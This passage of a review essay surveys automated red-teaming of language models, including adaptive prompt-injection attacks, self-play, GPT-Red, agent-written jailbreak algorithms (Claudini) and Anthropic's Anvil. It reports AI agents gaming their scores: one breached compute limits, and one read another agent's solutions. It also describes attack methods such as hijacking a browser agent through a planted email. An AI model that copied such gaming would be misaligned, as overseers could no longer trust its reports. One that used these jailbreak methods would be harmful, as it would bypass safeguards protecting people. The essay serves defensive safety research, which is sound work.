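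Nasr and colleagues conclude that the defences are largely broken. That is fair for Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini some defences did lower the attack success rate at this budget, with spotlighting cutting it from 75% to 47%. The researchers expect that more parallel searches would bring the success rate on GPT-5 Mini close to that on other models. They also report high variance between runs, so small differences in the table mean little. PIGuard was the most resistant classifier, but with it Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

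Knowing the defence helped the attacker in the MELON tests. Against Llama 3.3 70B, search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without that knowledge and in 95% when the researchers gave the attacker full details of the defence.

People still did better than the automated search. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario and the search had one run. Three individuals attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

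The study excluded defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted content, because the attack would be bound to fail in most of the study's scenarios. These defences limit what an agent can do, since it can't change its plan in response to what it reads.

The attackers could also learn to exploit the scoring. In one experiment with StruQ, an attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This earned a high score but was weak evidence of how well the defence worked. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

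Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of defences trained on known attacks to earlier results with image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the current version of the classifier throughout training did help, but only against the kinds of attack used. Self-play applies the same idea to language models.

### Self-play and its guarantee

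In self-play, the attacker and the defender train at the same time. When the attacker finds a weakness, the defender learns to fix it. The old attack then stops earning reward, so the attacker has to find a new one.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to get past the defender, which then answers it. In each role, the model can reason privately before it writes. To keep the defender from winning by refusing everything, half the original requests are harmless, and the attacker also earns reward if the defender refuses one of those.

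Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect safety from this. Let r be the score that a reward model gives the defender's answer, from −1 to 1. An unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and a safe and helpful answer can score more. The defender tries to maximise the average score and the attacker to minimise it. Their theorem concerns a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. It states that at such an equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof is by contradiction:

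1. Suppose some prompt still draws an unsafe answer, with a score of −1.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the average score to −1. At equilibrium it must already be doing at least as well, so the average score is −1.
3. The defender could switch to refusing everything and raise the average to at least 0.
4. The defender can therefore improve by changing its own strategy, so this wasn't an equilibrium.

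The guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't show that it will. "Safe" means safe according to the reward model, so the guarantee doesn't rule out harmful answers that the reward model misses. It also covers only prompts that the training rules allow the attacker to send.

The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but real models choose their answers partly at random. For them, the same argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. A prompt the attacker never uses at equilibrium could still draw harmful answers some of the time, if good answers kept the average from falling below 0. An adversary could then repeat the prompt until the model gave a harmful answer.

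The condition about refusals is the hardest to meet in practice. Step 3 requires a defender that can refuse everything without penalty, but the training penalises refusals of harmless requests. Liu and colleagues treat the ban on such refusals as a limit on which defenders are allowed, and say the theorem still holds within that limit. But the limit excludes a defender that refuses everything, so the proof needs a different one. A defender that refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one would work, but assuming it is available means assuming much of what the training is supposed to produce.

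The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. Self-play also improved the defenders. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, originally gave harmful answers to 74% of one set of disguised harmful requests. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to 51%, and self-play reduced it to 37%. Both methods included the same additional training to preserve the model's conversational quality.

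The defenders were still far from secure against attackers they hadn't trained with. By the end of self-play, they avoided harmful answers to nearly all of their own attacker's prompts, but PAIR still succeeded on 10.8% of requests against the 14-billion-parameter model, about half the original rate of 21.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, an automated attack that runs over several messages, fell only from 76% to 66%. The experiments were small, taking two to four hours on four processors, so it is unclear whether self-play would generalise better at a larger scale.

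### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* set out the aim of using more powerful AI to find models' mistakes at scale and train those models to be safer. In December 2025 the company described how it was doing this for ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser in which an AI agent can click, type and send emails for the user.

According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company used reinforcement learning to train a leading language model to plant instructions that would hijack Atlas's browser agent. The attacker could first test an attack in a simulator, which returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker had an advantage over a real adversary.

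The attacker found ways to lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company also used the attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

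OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the update, so its account shows that the attacker found real weaknesses but not how many remained. The company wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI published much more about a successor, GPT-Red. *GPT-Red* describes the attacker's training as the largest documented safety training run for a language model. The attacker started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained in self-play against a population of other OpenAI models.

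Each training scenario starts with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing software. GPT-Red can edit one tool result or a few unprotected files, and has a goal such as getting the defender to leak private data. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks give it zero reward if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real adversary couldn't reach. The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it gains little from stopping work.

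In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much like the attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender. OpenAI got more variety by using many defenders with different weaknesses. It trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed models, then replayed each successful attack on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weakness. Using a population of targets therefore helps keep attacks varied, which was also the purpose of Beutel and colleagues' diversity reward.

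OpenAI's main test of the finished attacker, GPT-Red, used scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red's training hadn't included these scenarios. According to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*, the model found a successful attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

GPT-Red's advantage came partly from being able to test and revise its attacks. GPT-5.5, which was prompted to attack but not specially trained for it, did about as well as the humans when it could not test its attacks, and much better when it could query the target. GPT-Red did better still, even when both models made the same number of queries. The paper cautions that humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. People had beaten automated search in Nasr and colleagues' contest, but that study counted a scenario as broken if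 any of its many contestants succeeded, and its search method did not use an attacker trained for the task.

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, so the two probably have similar general ability, and most of the difference in their results should come from attack training. In a second test, both tried to steal data from a coding agent that ran on GPT-5.4 mini, in scenarios that were new to GPT-Red. They did about equally well on the easier scenarios, but only GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder ones. With ten scenarios and three runs for each attacker, the result is suggestive rather than precise.

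GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its assigned goals against the live agent: getting it to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and tests of new safeguards were under way when it published the results.

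Together these tests show that a trained attacker can transfer to new scenarios and systems, though individual attacks transfer less reliably. When the researchers replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on other GPT versions, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. The paper names only OpenAI models as targets, so it's less clear how well GPT-Red would do against another company's models.

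### What training on GPT-Red's attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own products more robust. It used earlier versions of the attacker to train each new production model, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. It then used the finished GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI keeps the attacker private.

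The results cover two kinds of prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attack is in a message to the model and tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as a developer's order to keep a code secret. In an indirect injection, the attack is in something the model reads while working, such as a web page.

| Result | What OpenAI counted | Type of injection |
|---|---|---|
| 84% for GPT-Red, 13% for humans | Scenarios with a successful attack on GPT-5.1 | Indirect |
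| Below 4% | GPT-Red's attempts that succeeded on GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios | Indirect |
| 0.05% | GPT-Red's attempts that succeeded on GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct |
| Six times fewer failures | GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on OpenAI's hardest benchmark, compared with its best production model four months earlier | Direct |

These figures use different measures, so the 84% and the 0.05% can't be compared directly. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a working attack, with the chance to test drafts first. The 0.05% is the average success rate per attempt on a different type of injection, or one success in 2,000 attempts. If every attempt had that chance independently, an adversary who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success. The figure of below 4% is the closest match to the 84% because it comes from the same contest scenarios, but it is also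 an average over attempts.

The improvement is still large. One type of attack, which imitates the target's own reasoning, succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 4% on GPT-5.6. OpenAI also reports that the model's ordinary capabilities didn't decline and that it didn't start refusing legitimate requests, which could easily have made it look safer.

Most of the evidence concerns prompt injection. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, attacks spread over several messages, and attacks hidden in images. None of the figures in the table measures how well GPT-5.6 refuses harmful requests from its users.

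### Does the robustness extend to other attackers?

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then used GPT-Red to test it. A low success rate for those attacks could mean that the model had learned to resist prompt injection in general, or only GPT-Red's style of attack. The defences in Nasr and colleagues' study had also looked strong against the attacks their developers knew about. Self-RedTeam's defenders were nearly perfect against their own attacker but often failed against X-Teaming.

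*GPT-Red* reports tests of GPT-5.6 on material that OpenAI kept out of its training. The researchers ranked one set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of software tasks in which an agent edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these tests. Its robustness therefore generalised to attacks that were harder than those in training or came from unfamiliar settings. Many strong attacks still worked, although OpenAI says that scoring errors make a perfect result impossible on some tests. GPT-Red wrote the attacks, so the results show robustness to new attacks from an attacker that the model had already trained against.

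The test in the contest scenarios was adaptive because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, so the figure of below 4% is stronger evidence than any fixed list of attacks could provide. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself might find weaknesses that GPT-Red's training had not rewarded it for finding.

To test GPT-5.6 on attacks from a different source, OpenAI used the injections that people had written for the 2025 contest. After the researchers corrected one scoring error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted all of them. This shows that the training also helped against attacks unlike GPT-Red's. But the test used a fixed set of old attacks, and GPT-5 Mini had also resisted every static attack in Nasr and colleagues' study before adaptive search broke it in 75% of scenarios. GPT-5.6 also did better than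 GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust, an outside collection of human-written attacks, which has the same limitation.

OpenAI provides strong evidence that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red's attacks and similar ones, and moderate evidence that it resists prompt injection more generally. Testing it against skilled people or independently trained attackers, with many attempts and full knowledge of the defences, would be harder.

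## AI agents that carry out the attack research themselves

The attacker models described so far, including trained ones like GPT-Red, write text for a target model. People designed the rest of the method, including how many prompts to try, which ones to keep and what to reward. Since 2025, researchers have also given this design work to AI agents, which write attack programs, run them, study the results and decide what to try next.

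*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, is an early measure of how well agents do attack research. It tests whether an agent can, on its own, break 75 defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier mislabels them. According to a summary in *Claudini* (2026), the best agents reached 21% success on real-world defences and 75% on ones built like puzzles from a security contest. A contest puzzle has a flaw that its maker meant someone to find, which probably explains much of the difference. The agents tailored each attack to a single defence.

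### An agent that writes attack algorithms

*Claudini* first appeared in March 2026, and its researchers later revised it. They set agents a more general task, which was to write attack algorithms that would work on requests and models the agents hadn't practised on. The algorithms are descendants of the white-box attack GCG. The attacker chooses a text t that it wants the target to produce, then searches for the string x that, added to the request, minimises

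loss(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | input containing x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the target gives to each successive piece of t. The loss is zero if the target is certain to produce the text, and it rises as the text becomes less likely. The agent never writes x itself. It writes the program that searches for x.

The main agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in the company's coding tool with free use of a computing cluster. It started with the code and results of 33 published attacks and a script that scored new ones. In each round it read the existing attacks and results, wrote a new variant, ran it and studied the score before planning the next. Every variant had the same computation limit and the same string length, so none could score higher just by searching for longer. The researchers could step in if the agent cheated or got stuck.

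In the first experiment, the agent designed algorithms to make GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a safeguard classifier whose weights OpenAI has published, label a harmful request as safe. It developed them on a single request, using 10^15 arithmetic operations per attack, which a modern AI chip can perform in a few seconds. The final test used 40 other requests, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and allowed 300 times as much computation. The researchers ran the whole process twice, with 100 rounds each time.

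| Algorithm | Loss on the practice request | Loss on the 40 new requests | Success on the 40 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG, the best published method | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Best from the agent's first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Best from the agent's second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

I-GCG fitted the practice request almost perfectly but did much worse on the new ones. With 40 requests, the 95% confidence intervals are about 33% to 63% for I-GCG and 65% to 90% for the best agent-written algorithm, so the agent's lead is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The 75% and 80% are also slightly too high, because each is the score of the version in its run that did best on those same 40 requests, and some of that version's advantage will have been luck.

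In the second experiment, the agent's algorithms had to make small open models produce random strings, so there was no harmful content and no meaning to exploit. The researchers switched the agent to another model whenever progress stalled. For comparison, they used Optuna, a standard tuning program, to search for better settings for 25 of the published methods, with 100 trials each. The sixth version of Claude's algorithm beat the best of those 2,500 trials, and version 82 had a loss more than ten times lower.

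The researchers then tried version 82, unchanged, on prompt injection against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist such attacks. The algorithm made the model output a fixed word instead of following the user's instructions in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned published method. Nasr and colleagues had already broken MetaSecAlign without using its weights, so its weakness was already known. The algorithm's success is more interesting because it was developed on unrelated models for a meaningless task.

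### Recombination more than invention

Most of the progress in *Claudini* came from merging published attacks and adjusting their settings. Version 82, for example, came after the agent had written two variants of a published method called ADC, combined them, and tried 46 further versions that differed only in their settings.

The researchers found few new ideas, and most were ways to get the search moving again when it stopped improving, such as changing part of the string at random. These had mixed results. On random strings, the best version that used one reached a loss of 0.37, compared with 0.12 for version 82. The algorithm that succeeded on 80% of requests against the safeguard classifier also used one, iterated local search, which was new to this kind of attack, although optimisation researchers had described it in a handbook by 2003.

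In a further test, the agents started without the library and had only GCG and internet access. Claude's best loss on the practice strings rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 1.06 to 6.03. The strongest published method scored 3.78 with its original settings and 1.70 after tuning, so Claude without the library beat only the untuned version. Claude still partly relied on other people's work, because it found another published attack online and used it. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG.

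The researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. Their agents could only test complete attacks, while a person might check a search partway through and follow a hunch. The lower bound is plausible, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.6, but the experiments don't measure how much a stronger model or the ability to inspect unfinished searches would add.

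Originality matters less to a company defending a product than to a scientific journal, because an attack that recombines known methods gets through just as well. But if the methods behind the next attack are already published, the company can run the same search before an adversary does. *Claudini* therefore proposes that any new defence should, at a minimum, withstand an agent's attack research. It also warns that researchers who compare a new attack with untuned older ones may be measuring the effect of their own extra tuning.

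### Four agents and two kinds of cheating

The revised paper compares agents built on four models. The table gives the loss (lower is better) for each agent's best algorithm and for the strongest published method.

| Agent or method | Loss on practice strings | Loss on new strings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Published method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
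| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Published method, original settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |

Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, did about as well as Opus 4.6, and both did far better than GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model on which GPT-Red was based. The comparison gives little evidence about whether a generally stronger model makes a better attack researcher, because the agents ran in three different coding tools and the scores varied widely from string to string. Opus and Kimi arrived at the same central idea independently, possibly because it was the easiest good idea to reach from the same library.

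GPT-5.5 ranked low partly because the researchers told it to stop using a shortcut and left the result out of their main comparison. Within eight attempts, the agent had found that the input was longer than the target string, so it could put the string in the input from the start. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new strings, the best score of any agent, but didn't improve the search. When the researchers tried the shortcut version on MetaSecAlign, it did worse than the tuned published method.

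Claude also began to cheat late in its first run against the safeguard classifier, after about 95 versions. It used longer strings than the budget allowed, hunted for lucky random starting points and began each search from the previous best answer. Its practice score improved greatly, but its results on new requests didn't. In another run, GPT-5.5 found that a Claude agent was using the same processors, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers had to rewind the experiment. An agent doing attack research therefore needs a hidden test set, and probably a person checking how it got its scores.

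### What human testers achieved against safeguard classifiers

The algorithms in *Claudini* need the target's weights, which outsiders don't have for commercial products. Companies also put safeguard classifiers around their most capable models, and until 2026 the main evidence for how well the classifiers worked came from people trying to get past them.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented defense. In the company's account of the first contest, which Willison quotes on a programming blog, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would work on all ten forbidden questions. The prototype withstood the contest, but Anthropic conceded that it refused too many requests and needed a lot of extra computation. A version that needed less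 computation added only 0.38% to the refusal rate. Anthropic based its claim that this version was about as robust on automated tests, not another contest.

In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It combines separate classifiers with linear probes, which are very small classifiers that read the model's internal calculations as it runs. Anthropic reports that the system uses one-fortieth as much computation as its baseline classifier and refuses 0.05% of requests in ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, no attack drew answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This standard is demanding for attackers, because a jailbreak that fully answered only seven of the questions would count as a failure.

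Long human testing had also made the original classifiers look safer than they were. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says they had withstood over 3,700 hours of human testing, with only one fully successful attack. The institute then built a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against them, and believes it was the first automated attack to succeed. The attacking program had no inside information, and its only feedback was whether the classifier had blocked each input.

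### Anvil

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its own chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The bug bounty pays outsiders who report working jailbreaks. In the original text of the goal, which is kept in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company expressed "moderate confidence" that it would meet the goal by January 2027.

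Anthropic met the goal in October. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that an automated system attacked the same three generations of biological weapons classifiers, with the same eight questions, as the bounties held between April and September 2026. The system found a better jailbreak than the best human submission for 23 of the 24 pairs of question and classifier, and an equally good one for the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

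Anthropic named the system Anvil in a technical write-up in November, which the Chinese technology news site 智东西 covered at length in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Anvil runs many independent Claude agents in parallel. Each agent attacks the target, reads the result and changes its approach. Researchers can suggest starting strategies. Like the agents in *Claudini*, Anvil's agents choose their own line of investigation, but they also carry out the attacks themselves.

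The bounty hunters had been finding less and less. In one bounty, they spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks, and found a serious jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average for the same number of requests, so its lead didn't come only from sending more requests. Its three universal jailbreaks scored higher than the two best that people had submitted.

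The write-up also compared attacks by people and Anvil, using samples that Claude sorted into 54 strategies. Both used 30 of these, only people used 18, and only Anvil used six. Anvil scored higher on average with 21 of the 30 shared strategies. The six that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. Anvil's main advantage was therefore in how well it carried out its strategies, as with the agents that recombined published algorithms. People tried a wider range of ideas. Some of the overlap may come from strategies that the researchers gave Anvil at the start.

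Anthropic ran the system, judged the severity of the results and reported the win. Independent scoring would be better evidence, though it is unlikely to reverse the result because the questions were fixed and the margin was wide.

### The cyber tests

For cyberattacks, a jailbreak must get the target model to work through a whole attack in a simulated environment, not just give up information, without triggering its classifiers. 智东西 reports that Anvil got a protected version of Claude Opus 5 to complete most of the tasks in four benchmarks. In one benchmark, each task involved exploiting a past flaw in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. The hardest tasks averaged about 2,800 messages each. Most tasks needed 100 to 1,000 messages with the classifiers off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The classifiers raised the cost of an attack by up to 28 times but didn't prevent it.

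Anthropic also hired outside experts to attack four versions of its models on six tasks, again making 24 pairs of model and task. They tried 22 and reported breaking 11. Anthropic accepted only two of these, because in the other nine the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anvil broke all 24 under the strict rule, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to find its first success.

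The strict rule is right for measuring how well one model's safeguards work. But a criminal has no reason to follow it and would use a less protected model for whatever the protected one refuses. The experts' 11 successes may therefore be a better guide to how much protection customers get in practice than the accepted two.

Test results depend heavily on which system is attacking. With a similar budget, Anthropic's previous automated tester completed 75 of 124 cyber tasks and Anvil completed 118. In June 2026 Anthropic had announced that automated testing succeeded 5.4% of the time against its new model Fable 5, down from 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. Like Anvil's predecessor, the tester in that study could rewind a conversation after being blocked, so it was probably the same system or a closely related one. The drop is good evidence that Fable 5 was harder to break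 than Opus 4.8, but the 5.4% figure is a poor estimate of how often a better attacker would succeed.

Anvil also provides clearer evidence than *Claudini* on whether stronger agents do better. 智东西 reports that more capable Claude models usually broke a larger share of targets when used in Anvil. The surrounding system stayed the same across these models, whereas it varied across the four agents compared in *Claudini*.

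### What a developer's access is worth

Anthropic had advantages that an outsider would lack when it attacked its own products. The most important was probably a Claude model with its safeguards switched off. When the researchers switched the safeguards on for the attacking model, up to 97% of Anvil's sessions were blocked, 85% of those at the first request. A customer who gave Anvil's task to an ordinary Claude account would therefore seldom get past the first request.

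According to 智东西, Anvil could also probe the classifier's scores, which its predecessor could not do. An ordinary user learns only that a request was blocked, but a score shows whether a revision came closer to getting through, so an attacker can make progress even while every attempt fails. More than 84% of Anvil's cyber sessions included at least five consecutive attempts to find the boundary between what the classifier allowed and what it blocked. An outsider who did this could lose their account.

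Outsiders could eventually gain each of these advantages or do without it. UK AISI's automated attack worked without scores, and Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download and modify, did about as well as Opus 4.6 at writing attack algorithms. An adversary can also open many accounts. Anvil's speed is therefore best read as an estimate of how fast a well-resourced outsider might work once open models are as good as the Claude model Anvil uses.

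Anvil's results also don't set an upper limit on what outsiders can find. In the biological tests, people used 18 strategies that Anvil didn't, and a developer that relied on Anvil alone could miss the weaknesses such strategies exploit. Anthropic has kept outside testers involved and says that specialists at UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have "materially improved" the security of Anthropic's systems.

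### Using the same loop to build defences

Once an automated attacker is fast enough, a developer can test every new version of a defence with it. Anthropic did this for classifiers meant to stop customers from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. Human experts sent about 102,200 requests before they found their first substantial leak. The automated attacker, Anvil, needed 435 requests, though this count leaves out the computation its agents used to think between requests. The worst leaks found by the experts and by Anvil were about equally serious.

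The researchers then collected 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. This cut the time needed to evaluate a classifier from about a day to three hours and still ranked the versions in the same order. 智东西 gives these results for successive versions of the defence:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks, replayed unchanged, that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
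| Requests Anvil needed before half its sessions succeeded, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed before half its sessions succeeded, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate of extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success rate of extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The classifier improved almost eightyfold against replayed attacks but only about threefold against Anvil, which could adapt. Nasr and colleagues found the same gap between static and adaptive tests, though here a company measured it internally. The figures from real traffic are encouraging because they come from people with no connection to Anvil, but Anthropic introduced other protections over the same period and doesn't credit Anvil with the whole decline.

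A developer can also make a classifier stricter without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, and says it widened this margin for Fable 5. An agent told only to reduce successful attacks could likewise block more harmless and low-risk requests and appear to have solved the problem.

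In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) asked an agent to do the defender's job. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol a copy of Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, with its refusals removed, and 12 hours to make it safe again. The agent wrote example conversations, trained the model on them, tested the result on 338 questions, and then started over using what it had learned. To keep the agent from simply teaching the model to refuse everything, Skye and Eam disqualified any version whose refusal rate on harmless requests was more than five percentage points above the starting model's.

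The final test used 337 other questions, and a judge model scored each answer three times. The starting model gave harmful help in 470 of 663 judgments, Google's official version in 26, and the agent's version in one. But the agent's version refused harmless requests in 25 of 348 judgments, or 7.2%, compared with none for the starting model, so it broke the five-point rule that it had satisfied on the practice questions. Both sets of questions came from the same two benchmarks. The experiment shows that an agent can restore refusals quickly, but nobody ran an adaptive attack on the finished model, so it doesn't show that the refusals would survive PAIR, let alone Anvil.

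Anthropic has tried something similar with Claude agents on ten kinds of alignment failure, and has released its software. It calls the results "early positive signals", but cautions that its tests only approximate real misbehaviour and that it didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

Defence research is harder to automate because success is harder to measure. An attacking agent needs only one working attack and can usually check it by running it. A defending agent has to improve a score that estimates resistance to attacks nobody has tried yet, while keeping the model useful. Testing against an adaptive attacker while developing the defence, as Anthropic did with its reasoning classifiers, makes the score more realistic, although the defence may then work best against that particular attacker.

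## Whether attack is outpacing defence from one model generation to the next

Published results so far differ on whether attack is outpacing defence, depending on which of three comparisons the tester makes. A tester can run the same attacker against newer targets, run newer attackers against the same target, or match each target with the best attacker from the same period.

### Three trends in one table

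Suppose researchers took the best attacker and the best target from each of three years and tested every pairing with the same number of attempts. They might get success rates like these, which are invented.

| | Year 1 target | Year 2 target | Year 3 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 attacker | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| Year 2 attacker | 70% | 40% | 15% |
| Year 3 attacker | 90% | 70% | 40% |

Each attacker's success rate falls along its row as targets improve, and the success rate against each target rises down its column as attackers improve. The rate stays at 40% along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which pairs attackers and targets of the same year. A developer who quoted the top row as proof that its models are getting safer would be right about that comparison, as would a critic who quoted the left-hand column as proof that they are getting more dangerous.

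The trends along the rows and columns don't determine the trend along the diagonal, where the attacker and target come from the same year. Success would still fall along every row and rise down every column whether the Year 3 attacker succeeded against the Year 3 target 60% of the time or only 25%. The capability-gap formula of Panfilov and colleagues predicts constant success along the diagonal when attackers and targets advance equally, but it leaves out changes in safety training, attack training and safeguard classifiers.

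### The same attacker against newer targets

Most published comparisons between generations keep the attacks fixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports tests run before the model's September release, includes four such comparisons with Fable 5, released in June. All four measure prompt injection without the probes that Anthropic normally adds to its products to detect injected instructions.

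| Setting | Attacks | Attempts per scenario | What the figure counts | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1,804 attacks from contests for human testers | 15 | Chance of at least one success | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Attacks found by testing Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | Successful attempts | 6.04% | 2.64% |
| Using a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker | 200 | Successful attempts | 2.50% | 0.07% |
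| Coding, 40 scenarios | Shade | 200 | Successful attempts | 9.70% | 9.26% |

The two figures in each row can be compared with each other, but not with figures in other rows. Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 in three settings. It showed no progress in coding because that test mostly compared an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with itself. When Anthropic's cyber classifier flags a request to a Fable model, the product passes the request to Opus 4.8, which gave 99% of the answers for Fable 5 in the coding test and 95% of those for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests directly, and no attack succeeded on those.

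Anthropic also tested jailbreaks for cyberattacks. The attacker was a model without safeguards that could make 400 calls to the target, see which requests the classifiers had blocked, and rewind the conversation to try something else. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 were about equally robust to it. In June, Anthropic reported the sharp drop from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. It has since changed the tasks and the grader, so the June rates can't be compared with the September ones. It reran the test on Fable 5 and three other models, so the September results can be compared with one another.

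Tests by human experts cover a longer period. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes specialists' attempts to find universal jailbreaks for biological misuse requests in two leading systems released six months apart. They broke the older system in ten minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than seven hours and a new method to break the newer one. The time required rose about fortyfold, though this result covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects.

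Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, describes a similar change in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). In the company's first contest, in 2024, people could usually jailbreak models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic within about a day. Fredrikson says the labs have since made their models substantially more robust. The labs are Gray Swan's customers, so he is not a neutral source, but his account agrees with the institute's measurements.

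The other large developers report the same trend. GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red's attacks far better than earlier OpenAI models did, and OpenAI describes the successor, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that old contest attacks also rarely work on recent Gemini models.

Progress isn't steady from one release to the next, however. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark but scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests. Resistance to attack can also improve while ordinary refusals get slightly worse. When Anthropic sent undisguised harmful requests without its app's added instructions, Fable 5 gave a harmless response 96.94% of the time and Fable 5.1 94.67%. Strict grading of answers about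 illegal drugs explains most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5, another recent Claude model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test, but refused malicious requests to act as an agent less often than any other model in the comparison.

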